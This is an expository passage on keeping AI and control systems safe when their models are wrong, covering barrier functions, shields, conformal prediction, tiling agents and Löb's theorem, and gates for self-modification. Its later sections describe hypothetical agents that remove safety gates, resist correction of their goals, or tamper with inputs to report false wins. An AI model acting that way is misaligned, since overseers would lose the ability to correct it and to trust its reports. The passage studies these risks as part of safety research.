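The filter for the car used the barrier h = d − v²/10, which assumes that the brakes can slow the car by 5 m/s². Suppose a wet road allows only 4. At 20 m/s and 40 m from the wall, h is 0, so the filter treats the state as safe and orders full braking. The car's speed at the wall is then given by

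v² = 20² − 2 · 4 · 40 = 80

so it hits the wall at about 9 m/s. Full braking should have kept h constant, but with 4 m/s² its rate of change is −20 + (20/5) · 4 = −4, so h immediately becomes negative.

Starting further away may not help. A driver who braked at once from 60 m away would stop after 50 m. But if the AI always requests full throttle, the filter brakes only as much as its condition requires. It first commands braking of more than 4 m/s² when the car is about 26 m from the wall and still moving at 15 m/s. Stopping from there takes more than 28 m on the wet road, so the car hits the wall at nearly 5 m/s.

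Designing for braking of 4 m/s² changes the barrier to h = d − v²/8 and restores the guarantee. It also raises the distance required at 20 m/s from 40 m to 50 m, even on dry days. Ice that allowed only 2 m/s² would break the guarantee again, because stopping from 20 m/s would take 100 m.

### Shields for a range of probabilities

Probabilistic shields have a similar problem if engineers estimate the probabilities from data. An action that caused no crash in 100 trials has an estimated risk of zero, but its true risk could be several per cent. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, therefore compute a shield for a whole set of possible probabilities. They extend the method in which the agent has a budget q of permitted risk and declares how to divide it among the possible next states. If P(s, a) is the set of probability distributions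 that might be correct for action a in state s, the shield now requires

max Σ p(s′) · q(s′) ≤ q, where the maximum is over all p in P(s, a)

The total risk then stays within the starting budget for every distribution in the sets. The shield is also no stricter than necessary, because it permits every policy that would be safe for all those distributions.

The sets come from sampling. For each possible outcome of an action, a standard statistical formula gives an interval that contains the true probability with a chosen confidence. After 100 trials without a crash, the 95 per cent interval for the crash probability runs from 0 to 3.6 per cent, and after 1,000 such trials, from 0 to about 0.4 per cent. But all the intervals in the model have to be correct at the same time. With 1,000 possible transitions, each interval needs a much higher confidence, so the interval after 100 trials without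 a crash widens to 0 to 10 per cent.

No number of trials can prove that an outcome is impossible. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that the engineer knows which outcomes can happen or that every possible outcome has a probability of at least some known minimum.

The experiments tested the method on two versions each of three simulated tasks, with 10 to 20,000 samples for each action in each state. Whenever a robust shield existed, it met the required safety level. In a slippery version of Pac-Man, small samples left so much uncertainty that no robust shield existed. Shields based on single estimates often earned more reward but frequently missed the safety level at small and moderate sample sizes. Each safety measurement used only 15 episodes, so the proof is stronger evidence than the experiments, which could have missed rare violations by the robust shields.

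The proof applies to the environment that produced the samples. If the floor becomes more slippery afterwards, the true probabilities may no longer be in the sets.

### Shields that learn the environment

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) collect the samples while the agent learns, rather than in advance, and recompute the shield every 1,000 episodes.

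At first, the intervals are wide. If the risk of an action is somewhere between 10 and 30 per cent and the limit is 20 per cent, a cautious shield blocks it. The agent then never tries the action, so the interval never narrows. To prevent this, the agent takes a random action 5 per cent of the time, even if the shield would block it. If no action in a state meets the limit, the shield allows the safest one and any others within one percentage point of its risk. The method therefore reduces violations during training but does not guarantee a limit on them.

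In one task, the agent earned rewards by flying close to a gravity well. After training without a shield, 99.2 per cent of its episodes were unsafe. The adaptive shield reduced this to 3.9 per cent. A shield that had the true probabilities gave a similar figure, 4.5 per cent, but the agent earned more than twice as much reward with it. In a task about avoiding another aircraft, 8.3 per cent of episodes were still unsafe with the adaptive shield. The agent had found an imperfect route early on, and the shield kept it there because less explored routes had wider intervals and so appeared riskier.

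The shield adapts as its information improves, but Brorholt and colleagues assume that the world itself stays the same. Their database never discards old observations, so its estimates would lag if the world changed. Suppose a car skids in 1 per cent of 10,000 dry stops, and rain then raises the rate to 20 per cent. After 1,000 wet stops, the overall rate in the database is only 2.7 per cent. Discarding old data would correct the estimate sooner, but fewer data mean wider intervals, so the shield would block more actions.

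### Barriers with margins for measurement errors

Suppose a sensor reports the wall 5 m further away than it is. At 20 m/s and a true distance of 40 m, the filter for a dry road calculates h = 5 and requires braking of only 3.75 m/s². The filter keeps the reported distance positive, but the true distance is 5 m less, so the car can hit the wall. If the error is never more than 5 m, subtracting 5 m from every reading restores the guarantee. Errors in speed need a separate allowance. If the true speed could be 21 m/s when the sensor reports 20, the stopping distance could be 4.1 m longer than the filter calculates.

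Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, give a general method. A wrong measurement leads to a wrong command, so they make the barrier condition strict enough to tolerate some error in the command:

ḣ ≥ −α(h) + γ₁y + γ₂y²

Here y measures how strongly the command affects h, and the engineer chooses γ₁ and γ₂. For the car, y is v/5, and with α(h) = h the condition becomes

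a ≤ 5(h/v − 1) − γ₁ − γ₂v/5

The last two terms add braking. If the error in the command never exceeds γ₁, the original safe set stays invariant. If the error can be as large as some e > γ₁, h may fall to −(e − γ₁)²/(4γ₂) but no further. For example, with γ₁ = γ₂ = 1 and e = 3, h never falls below −1. An engineer can add these terms without knowing the largest measurement error, but needs to know it to work out which guarantee applies.

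Without limits on the actuators, some command always satisfies the stricter condition, but real brakes may be too weak. At h = 0, the car would need to brake at more than 5 m/s², so the designer would have to start from a barrier that assumes weaker brakes, as on the wet road.

In a simulation, a robot had to stay inside a corridor while false readings made it appear further from the walls than it was. With an ordinary barrier, it left the corridor at errors as small as 0.1. With the new barrier and γ₁ = γ₂ = 2, it stayed inside at that error, but kept close to the middle instead of following its intended path. Very large values of γ₁ and γ₂ can reduce the tolerance for errors, because small changes in the readings then change the command sharply. An earlier method, the measurement-robust barrier, requires a known limit on the error. In one example, the system's state grew without bound under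 that method once the error was large enough, but stayed bounded under the new barrier.

### Barriers that estimate unknown constants

Permanent margins are wasteful if conditions are usually good. Kamaldar (2026), in *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty*, has the controller estimate unknown constants, such as air resistance, while it runs. The model is

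ẋ = f(x) + F(x)θ + G(x)u

where u is the command, θ contains the unknown constants, and the functions f, F and G are known. A robust filter would enforce the barrier condition for the worst θ in a known range. Kamaldar's controller enforces it only for the current estimate of θ, which could be wrong just when the car is close to the edge.

The rule for updating the estimate addresses this danger. One part corrects errors in predicting the car's motion. Another grows without limit as h approaches zero and pushes the estimate towards values that make the controller more cautious. Kamaldar proves that under this rule the car stays in the safe set even if the estimate never becomes correct, provided θ is constant and within the known range.

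He compared the two approaches in a simulation of cruise control with unknown air and rolling resistance, where h was the distance to the car in front minus the required gap. Neither controller violated the requirement:

| Controller | Smallest h | Average h |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robust | 2.81 m | 6.27 m |
| Adaptive | 0.17 m | 0.53 m |

The adaptive controller's estimates did not converge to the true values, so the simulation also illustrates that safety does not depend on this.

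The theorem would not cover the wet road. It allows an unknown force to act on the car, but it assumes that the effect of each command is known and that commands can be arbitrarily large. The simulation limited the force on the car, so the theorem does not guarantee the simulation's good result either.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* turns past errors into a safety margin without any model of what causes them. Suppose an engineer measures 99 emergency stops on dry roads and records how far each one exceeded the predicted distance. To limit failures to δ = 5 per cent, the engineer sorts the n = 99 errors and uses the k-th smallest as the margin, where

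k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉ = 95

and the brackets mean rounding up. The guarantee requires the next stop to be *exchangeable* with the others, which means that all possible orders of the 100 errors are equally probable. The next error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so the probability that it is within the margin is at least 95 per cent. Ray's method for choosing a judge's threshold rests on the same argument.

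Suppose the margin is 1.5 m. On the wet road, a stop from 20 m/s takes 50 m instead of 40, so every such stop exceeds the margin and the failure rate rises from 5 to 100 per cent. Correia and Louizos (2025) point out in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* that exchangeability is often violated in practice and is difficult to verify.

The loss is limited if the change is small. The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. If this distance is 0.1, a margin that covers 95 per cent of cases under the old distribution covers at least 85 per cent under the new one. *C-GRPO* (2026) presents a bound of this kind. In its experiment, a language model calibrated on school mathematics stayed above the bound even on much harder science questions. But for the dry and wet stops, the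 distance is close to 1, so the bound guarantees almost nothing.

*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) distinguishes two main ways to repair the guarantee. One uses knowledge of the change to reweight the calibration data in advance. If a tenth of the recorded stops were on wet roads and half of future stops will be, each wet stop should count five times as much as before. If none of the recorded stops were on wet roads, reweighting can't help.

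The other approach widens the margin after a failure and narrows it after successes. This can keep the long-run share of failures near the target, but it is of little use if the first failure is a fatal crash.

Engineers may also have new data without knowing the correct answers. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) uses an image classifier's own guesses as substitutes. This recovered some of the lost coverage, but the classifier had to list more possible answers for each image.

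Updating safety margins can itself cause a shift, because the controllers then behave differently and may make different errors. The old calibration may therefore no longer apply, as *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes. *Conformal Policy Control* limits this effect by starting from a known safe policy and restricting how much more probable a new policy can make an action.

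### Checking the model while the system runs

A program can also compare the model's predictions with what happens. This is easiest for a model that lists every possible outcome. If the water in a tank rises by 5 levels when the model allows at most 4, the model is wrong. A probability usually takes many observations to refute. If the model gives a 1 per cent chance of slipping at each step and a robot slips 5 times in 100 steps, the model is probably wrong, because 5 or more slips would happen only about 0.3 per cent of the time if it were right.

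*An Error-Based Safety Buffer for Safe Adaptive Control* (Fisher, Autenrieb and Annaswamy, 2025) describes a controller that bases its safety margin on the gap between the real machine and a reference model simulated alongside it. The controller keeps the model further from the edge of the safe set than the current gap between model and machine. If the machine behaves unexpectedly, the gap and the margin grow. As the controller adapts, the gap closes and the margin shrinks to a small value chosen in advance.

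They prove that this is safe for unknown constants in a known range if the safe set is large compared with the initial uncertainty. A second version removes the size condition and also covers actuators of unknown strength, so it could suit brakes that deliver only 80 per cent of every command. But the model places no upper limit on commands, so it does not describe tyres that lose their grip above 4 m/s².

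*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) combines such a check with conformal prediction. The program infers from a simulated robot's recent movements how properties such as friction and mass currently affect it. Near an obstacle, the shield predicts the result of several possible actions and allows a safety margin based on recent prediction errors. It then chooses among the actions that still appear safe, or takes the least dangerous one if none do.

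Kwon and colleagues prove that the long-run share of unsafe steps is at most δ + ε(1 − δ), where δ is the rate at which prediction errors exceed the margin and ε accounts for steps on which the shield finds no safe action. With δ = 2 per cent and ε = 5 per cent, the limit is 6.9 per cent. The researchers trained the robots with friction, mass and similar properties set between 0.3 and 1.7, then tested them with more obstacles and at values from 0.15 to 0.3 and from 1.7 to 2.5. The full method, which also trains the policy to avoid risky actions, had few violations and performed its tasks well, while the other methods generally did worse on one or the other. The researchers still warn of "false confidence" when conditions differ too much from their assumptions or data.

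A check can detect a difference between the world and the model only once it affects something that the program measures. The car's measurements are the same on wet and dry roads until the filter orders braking of more than 4 m/s². In the example that starts at 60 m, this happens about 26 m from the wall, when the car needs more than 28 m to stop. An alarm at that point is too late to prevent the crash, because the car is already braking as hard as the road allows. A rain sensor, or a brief test of the brakes far from any obstacle, could reveal the wet road earlier.

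After an alarm, the system can increase its margins, slow down, switch to a backup controller or ask a person to take over. The response also has to be safe under the changed conditions. An emergency stop that assumes braking at 5 m/s² fails on a wet road just as the filter does, and the emergency braking on Gurriet's overloaded Segway came too late. Engineers therefore need to design the backup for the worst conditions the check might not have detected yet.

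### When a predicate changes its meaning

All these checks may pass even though a condition in the rule no longer does what its author intended. Suppose an assistant may send financial records only to addresses on an approved list, which includes the address of the user's accountant. The accountant's firm closes, and a stranger registers its old domain. The gate finds the address on the list and lets the assistant send the records to the stranger. The proof still guarantees that the records go only to listed addresses, but that no longer keeps them among people the user trusts.

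A wider margin doesn't help, because the gate has made no numerical error. People have to compare the gate's decisions with what they now want, for example by regularly reviewing a fresh sample. Test results can also become outdated when a company changes what an agent is allowed to do. For the approved list, the designer could make each approval expire after 90 days. The gate needs only a trusted clock to enforce this, but somebody still has to check who owns the address before renewing the approval.

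## Whether an AI can prove that its successors keep the prohibition

An agent that can write software might rewrite its own code or build another agent to take over its work. Researchers call the result its *successor* in either case. A proof about the first agent's gate covers the successor only if the successor has the same gate, and the successor may build its own successor. For a prohibition to last, every agent in the line must refuse to build a successor that would break it.

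An AI cannot predict every action of a successor more capable than itself (Vinge's principle), so it can't rely on forecasting to ensure that the successor keeps the prohibition. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares the AI to an employer who relies on an employee, except that the AI decides exactly what its successor is like and the successor is much more intelligent.

*Vingean reflection* is the problem of how an agent can justifiably trust a successor whose actions it cannot predict. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, by Soares and Fallenstein, includes it in the technical agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Much of the research concerns *tiling*. Properties tile if any agent that has them builds only successors that have them too.

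### An agent that acts only on proof

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied a simple agent of this kind. It reasons in a formal system S, a fixed set of axioms and rules whose proofs a program can check. It has a goal G, which could be "nobody ever exceeds the spending cap", and takes an action only after proving in S that the action leads to G. It now considers activating a successor that follows the same rule:

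1. The first agent reads the successor's code and proves that the successor takes an action only after finding a proof in S that the action leads to G.
2. It concludes that for every action b the successor takes, S proves "if the successor takes b, then G".
3. To activate the successor, it needs the statement "if the successor takes b, then G" itself, without the words "S proves".

Getting from step 2 to step 3 requires assuming that S is sound, meaning that whatever S proves is true. The people who chose S presumably believe this, but the agent can use only what it can prove in S.

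### Löb's theorem

Let Prov(A) mean "S proves A". The agent needs Prov(A) → A for every statement A of the form "if the successor takes b, then G". Löb's theorem applies to any system of this kind that includes ordinary arithmetic:

If S ⊢ Prov(A) → A, then S ⊢ A.

S can prove "if S proves A, then A is true" only when S can prove A anyway. If A is the statement 0 = 1, this conditional amounts to the claim that S is consistent. So if S proved its own consistency, it would also prove 0 = 1. This result is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

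The proof uses a sentence L that is equivalent to Prov(L) → A. Gödel's methods make it possible to write such a sentence for any A.

1. Suppose that S proves Prov(A) → A.
2. If S proves L, it also proves the equivalent sentence Prov(L) → A. It proves Prov(L) as well, because checking a given proof of L is a finite calculation. Together these give A. S can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves Prov(L) → Prov(A).
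3. Combining steps 1 and 2, S proves Prov(L) → A, which is equivalent to L. So S proves L.
4. S therefore proves Prov(L), and by step 3 it proves A.

Adding the missing assumption to S as an axiom does not solve the problem. The enlarged system has an axiom that whatever S proves is true, but no such axiom about its own proofs, so an agent that uses it still cannot approve a successor that uses it too. If the enlarged system did have such an axiom about its own proofs, then by Löb's theorem it would prove every statement the axiom covered, including "if the successor transfers the entire balance, nobody exceeds the cap", and an agent using it would approve anything.

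The obstacle affects even an agent that only delegates mathematics. *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems in S. When the assistant reports that it has proved A, the machine can conclude that S proves A, but not that A is true. To conclude that A is true, the machine has to fetch the proof and check it line by line, although it already knows the check will succeed. This is only tedious for one theorem, but an agent can't check the proofs behind its successor's future actions, because the successor hasn't found them yet.

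### A chain of ever weaker successors

Löb's theorem does not prevent a stronger system from proving that a weaker one is sound. Let S₀ be the original system, and let Sₙ₊₁ be Sₙ together with the axiom "if Sₙ proves A, then A" for every sentence A. An agent that reasons in S₁₀₀ can then approve a successor that reasons in S₉₉, and that successor can approve one that reasons in S₉₈.

After 100 replacements, the agent reasons in S₀ and cannot approve even an exact copy of itself. Starting at a higher level only delays this. An agent that began at level one million and replaced itself once a second would reach level zero in less than 12 days. Each successor can prove less than the last, even if it is faster and better at its work.

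### What the agent can prove by inspection

Step 1 of the agent's reasoning caused no difficulty. "Every action passes this fixed checker" is a *syntactic* guarantee, about the form of the successor's code and of the proofs it accepts. The agent can establish it by examining every path through the code, as engineers do to establish a loop invariant. "Every action is safe" is a *semantic* guarantee, about what the actions do, and it also requires the checker's logic to be sound.

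A syntactic guarantee can pass down a line of successors of any length. Suppose each agent activates a successor only if the checker accepts a proof that the successor uses the same checker in the same way. By induction, engineers can conclude that every agent in the line uses the checker this way. If they also believe that the logic is sound and describes the world correctly, they can conclude that every action is safe. The agents cannot prove that assumption themselves, so the engineers have to supply it.

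*Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) demonstrates this with a program that answers two questions: whether it would like some chocolate, and whether it accepts a given program as its successor. The designer wants every program in the line of successors to take the chocolate. If the program accepts only successors for which it can prove that all their descendants will take the chocolate, Löb's theorem prevents it from accepting itself.

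Payor redefines a good program as one that takes the chocolate and accepts only successors that are *provably* good in this same sense. The program can now prove itself good, because it takes the chocolate and its code accepts a successor only after finding a proof that the successor is good. People who trust the proof system can still infer that every descendant will take the chocolate.

Payor notes that the idea is not new and considers the method brittle. For example, the program rejects a successor that looks for a proof that a proof exists, even though such a successor is just as trustworthy if the logic is sound.

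A fixed gate avoids the problem more simply. The spending gate compares a sum with the cap instead of searching for a proof, and S can prove that this test enforces the cap. An agent can therefore prove that a successor with the same gate will keep to the cap, whatever else has changed. Löb's theorem becomes an obstacle when a successor may act on anything it proves, including proofs that rely on ideas the first agent never had. However, a fixed gate also prevents successors from replacing it with a better one based on their own reasoning.

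### Workarounds and their costs

Weaver gives the agent a weaker substitute for truth. A statement A is *assertible*, written □A, if it has a perfect rational justification. The axioms allow the step from A to □A but not from □A to A. A system with these axioms can prove that all its own theorems are assertible. Löb's theorem causes no problem because the system cannot then conclude that they are true.

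Weaver then changes the rule for acting so that if a statement A would permit an action, □A permits it too. When the assistant reports a proof of A, the machine can derive □A and act without checking the proof.

Letting Prov(A) permit whatever A permits would be simpler but would leave gaps. The machine might prove "A, or S proves A" without being able to prove either half. The combined statement would then not permit the action, even though each half should. In Weaver's system, each half implies □A, so the combined statement implies it too.

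The drawback is that the machine now proves only that the safety of its actions is assertible, not that the actions are safe. Weaver proves that if the original axioms are true, the extended system never proves that a false statement of arithmetic is assertible. Consistency isn't enough, because a consistent system can contain a false axiom, and extending such a system can yield the theorem that 0 = 1 is assertible. People must therefore still vouch for the truth of the axioms.

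This handles an assistant that is allowed to think but not act. Weaver suggests restricting successors to that role, which for a self-modifying machine could mean limiting which parts of its code it can rewrite. If successors are allowed to act, the first agent has to approve all their future judgements at once, which is much harder.

For that case, Weaver adds constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, … with the axioms κᵢ = κᵢ₊₁ + 1. Agent i may act only after proving that its action leads to G with κᵢ boxes in front. The first agent can prove that any action its successor takes will have an assertible justification for G with κ₂ boxes in front. "Assertible" adds a box, which makes κ₁, the number the first agent needs. Each agent can approve the next in this way, and all of them reason in the same system, so none is weaker than the one before it.

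No ordinary whole numbers satisfy these axioms, because κ₁ would have to be at least 1, at least 2, at least 3 and so on without end. Any finite selection of the axioms can be satisfied, so they produce no contradiction. But the agents are guaranteed only that G is assertible at a depth nobody can specify. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as "some unspecified very large number".

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper contains two other constructions. According to Weaver, both also produce an endless line of agents in which each can justify activating the next and deductive power never falls below a chosen level. Weaver says they also have "a nonstandard flavor" and doubts that any ordinary solution exists without a fundamental change to the problem. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013), which announced the paper, Yudkowsky called the solutions partial and left open how a self-modifying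 agent should make decisions when it has only probabilities.

### Does program analysis already solve the problem?

Some computer scientists doubt that the obstacle matters. Engineers routinely prove facts about programs, although Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every program. An agent could likewise choose a successor that is easy to analyse. For example, it could divide the successor's possible states into a finite number of groups and list the moves the successor might make between them, including any move it cannot rule out. It could then check in finite time whether any sequence of moves leads to a forbidden group.

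Researchers who work on the Löbian obstacle reply that the difficulty is trusting later agents' proofs, not undecidability. They accept that an agent that demands proofs will reject some harmless successors. But the first agent cannot analyse its millionth descendant, whose design may rest on principles not yet discovered. It can argue only that the millionth agent will be safe because the 999,999th builds only safe agents, and so on back to the start. That argument assumes that what later agents prove is true, and Löb's theorem does not let the first agent make that assumption.

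The objection succeeds for a spending cap, because each descendant can keep the same gate and the same proof. It fails if descendants have to replace the gate with one that the first agent could not have understood.

Critics also point out that people predict their own behaviour tolerably well without formal proofs, so an AI might do so too. The difficulty is that small risks accumulate. If each change to an agent preserves the prohibition with a probability of 99.9999 per cent, and the errors are independent, the probability that a million changes all preserve it is

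0.999999¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Informal reasoning would have to be far more reliable than that, or the agent would have to make far fewer changes.

### Trust based on probabilities

Abram Demski has continued to work on tiling and invited others to join in the LessWrong post *Seeking Collaborators* (Demski, 2024). When a commenter asked how important the Löbian obstacle is, someone, evidently Demski, replied "I have lost interest in the Löbian approach to tiling", because probabilistic results seem strong enough and need solutions that look less suspicious. The respondent also called proving a safety predicate for all actions "a worse paradigm" than proving safety properties of the system overall and then examining what happens when the assumptions are not exactly true.

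This is a reasonable criticism of an agent that must prove every action harmless in some broad sense. It is weaker against narrow prohibitions such as a spending cap, where a proof about all actions takes a few lines.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) develops the probabilistic approach. It credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. The agents in the paper maximize expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by probability. One agent trusts another, which may be its own later self, if the first does not prefer to modify the second.

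In their simplest theorem, the agent chooses its whole policy at once, with a response to every possible observation. They assume that utility depends only on what the agent does, not on how its code produces the behaviour. Any policy that involves self-modification is then exactly as good as one that produces the same behaviour without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because an agent that has already worked out all its future responses never has to trust a successor it can't predict.

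A second version of the agent chooses one response at a time and does not know its later choices in advance. The paper proves that this agent does not strictly prefer to modify itself either, but the proof needs strong assumptions. Each self-modification may change the response to only one observation. The agent's estimate of the value of its best later choice must also be at least as high as if it already knew that choice. The paper compares this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move.

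Later work relaxes some of these conditions. The earlier theorems assumed that self-modifications always work as intended. Demski's *understanding trust project update* (2026) describes a follow-up paper in which any action can have some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes the assumption about later choices by allowing an error whose average shrinks to zero as the agent learns.

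Even if its assumptions were realistic, such a theorem would not prove that an agent obeys a prohibition. An agent with a harmful goal could satisfy the same conditions and would have no more reason to change itself. An agent with no strict preference for staying the same might also modify itself.

### Whether an agent would keep the constraint

An agent that is able to pass a prohibition on to its successors may still have a reason not to. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, analysed this for agents that maximize utility. They imagine a chess-playing program that earns up to 1 unit of utility at each step for legal moves and wins. A bug in its text interface lets it enter a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it uses the command depends on how it evaluates the future:

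| Agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Policy it expects to follow later | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Either its present or its future policy | Enters the command |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Its present policy | Is indifferent and may damage itself |
| Realistic | Its present one | The policy it will really have | Does not enter the command |

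The hedonistic agent gives itself the highest possible score forever and then has no reason to play chess well. The ignorant agent does not account for how the command would change its later moves, so it has no reason to enter or avoid it. The realistic agent calculates that it would play worse chess if its score were constant, which is a loss by its present standard.

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts is just as good by the original utility function in the situations that actually arise. The agent may still rewrite itself, for instance to run faster. The proof assumes that neither the utility function nor the environment rewards or punishes self-modification itself. It does not rule out a chess-playing agent tampering with the chessboard program so that it reports wins that never happened, because that changes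 the agent's input and not its goal.

The theorem protects only what the utility function contains. If a spending cap exists only in a gate and the utility function counts completed tasks, a realistic agent has a reason to remove the gate whenever doing so would let it complete more tasks. Demski warns in *Seeking Collaborators* that people are "effectively in a fight with" their AI if it would remove its safety constraints given the chance.

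Putting the cap into the utility function gives the agent a reason to keep it, but if the designers wrote the wrong cap, a realistic agent would resist their attempts to correct it for the same reason. Everitt and colleagues add that such an agent may modify itself to stop learning new values or exploring, if learning or exploring would lower its expected utility as measured by its current utility function.

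These results assume perfect optimization. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied agents that fall slightly short of it. At the start, the agent's plan is at most ε worse than the best possible one. It discounts future utility by a factor of γ per step. By step t, self-modification may have reduced the value it can expect from then on by as much as

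min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ))

The second term is the most that the agent could achieve. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, that maximum is 100, and the bound reaches it at step 918. An agent could adopt a successor that is useless from that step on, because a loss of 100 so far ahead counts for less than 0.01 at the start. With stronger discounting, the successor could become useless sooner, by step 67 if γ = 0.9.

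Mistaken knowledge does not have this effect. If an agent optimizes perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to ε at each step, it keeps pursuing the same slightly wrong goal and loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), however long it runs. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the loss is at most 2 units out of 100.

The exponential loss is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues do not predict that real agents would suffer it. Their model also leaves out correction by people, which might stop the drift. But an agent that judges the future by its present goals would have a reason to resist correction if the drift had changed those goals.

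## Checking each self-modification before it takes effect

Engineers can check each change to an agent before it takes effect, instead of relying on the agent's own reasoning about its successors. The update loop needs a proposer that suggests new versions, a gate that accepts or rejects them, and a rule for what runs if nothing passes. The proposer can be the agent itself, another AI or a person. The new version must not start running until the check is complete.

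### The Gödel machine

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the *Gödel machine*, a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite raises its expected utility. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) explains that the proof has to compare making the change with carrying on as before, which includes continuing to search for proofs. The machine can handle an uncertain world if it has a probabilistic model of that world, but such a model and such a proof are hard to get for a change to a complex learning system.

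If the axioms are true, every rewrite is an improvement according to the machine's own utility function. But as with the realistic agents described earlier, a proven improvement might remove a spending cap that the utility function doesn't include.

### Why no gate accepts exactly the improvements

A gate that requires proofs will reject some good updates. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic gate can be both sound, meaning it accepts only improvements, and complete, meaning it accepts all of them.

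In their simplest case, a program is good if it outputs 1 when given the input 0, and bad if it outputs anything else or runs forever. The current program, p, outputs 0. For any gate that always reaches a decision, someone can write a candidate q that works as follows:

1. Run the gate on the proposal to replace p with q.
2. If the gate accepts, output 0.
3. If the gate rejects, output 1.

A standard theorem allows q to refer to its own code in this way. If the gate accepts q, q is no better than p, so the gate is unsound. If the gate rejects q, q is an improvement, so the gate is incomplete.

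For a gate that judges one candidate at a time, this is close to Rice's theorem, as Moser and colleagues acknowledge. Their proof adds an explicit candidate that defeats the gate, and they extend it to several variations:

- A program that only has to find one improvement in a list of proposals, if there is one, also fails, even if it can read the code that generates the list.
- A gate that tosses coins and errs with a probability of at most one third is impossible too, because an ordinary program could work through every possible sequence of tosses and take the majority verdict.
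- Hiding the gate's code makes q harder to write, but q still exists, and a proposer may learn to predict the gate from its past decisions.

The theorem does not apply to a gate that consults a person, since a person is not a program of this kind. The person may still judge incorrectly.

A sound gate is still possible, but it has to reject q. That loses one good update without making the system less safe. The most extreme sound gate rejects everything. A more useful one, like the Gödel machine's, accepts a candidate only if it has a proof that the candidate is an improvement. Moser and colleagues show that such a gate misses infinitely many improvements. The reason is that p may be bad because it runs forever, and no sound proof system can prove nontermination for every program that runs forever.

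### How a score can rise while performance falls

A time limit on the test removes the contradiction. The gate runs each candidate for at most T steps and counts only the answers given in that time. To work as designed, q would have to run the gate, which in turn runs q for up to T steps, so q can't finish in time. It scores 0, and the gate rightly rejects it. If the number of candidates is also limited, a program can find an improvement, as measured by this time-limited score, whenever the list contains one.

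However, the limited score may not reflect what people care about. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates that each raise the score and lower the true performance. Suppose there are ten tasks, and the original program solves all of them correctly but too slowly for the test. Each update makes the program solve one more task quickly and answer another one wrongly:

| Updates accepted | Correct in time | Correct but late | Wrong | Measured score | True score |
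| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

This can happen without anyone trying to deceive the gate. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer limit, which would reveal the lost answers.

A prohibition is easier to preserve across updates than a score. If every version needs a proof that it obeys the spending cap, a series of updates cannot gradually erode the cap, because the check compares each version with the cap rather than with the previous version.

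### Changes that come with their own proofs

Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, describes a gate of this kind. The gate checks only whether a change preserves a chosen property, not whether it is an improvement. The proposer, which can be a person, a language model or a search program, has to supply the evidence.

Amin's example is a programming language in which programs can change the interpreter that runs them. Operations come first, so (+ 1 2) means 1 + 2 and gives 3. The expression (2 3 4) normally has no value, because 2 is not an operation. Someone proposes that a number in first position should mean multiplication by that number. The proposal includes a Lean proof that the change is a *conservative extension*, meaning that any expression that already had a value keeps it. The gate checks the proof and admits the change. From then on, (2 3 4) gives 24 and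 (+ 1 2) still gives 3.

Another proposal would double every numerical result, so (+ 1 2) would return 6. No valid proof of conservative extension exists for this change, so the gate rejects it before it can affect any program.

If each version preserves the values of the one before, then by induction every version preserves the original's values, no matter how many changes are made.

A change that preserves old values can still be unsafe. A payment script that contains (2 3 4) by mistake used to stop there with an error, but after the change it carries on and may make the payment. The designer therefore has to choose a property that covers the danger. For the spending cap, the gate that checks self-modifications could require a proof that the new code still sends every payment through the spending gate.

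### Who may change the gate

An agent that can rewrite its gate can make it admit any change. In Amin's language, the interpreters form a tower in which each level runs the one below. A gate's rules are stored one level above it, and a program can change them only if the gate at that higher level admits the change. The same question then arises of whether the program can rewrite the higher gate.

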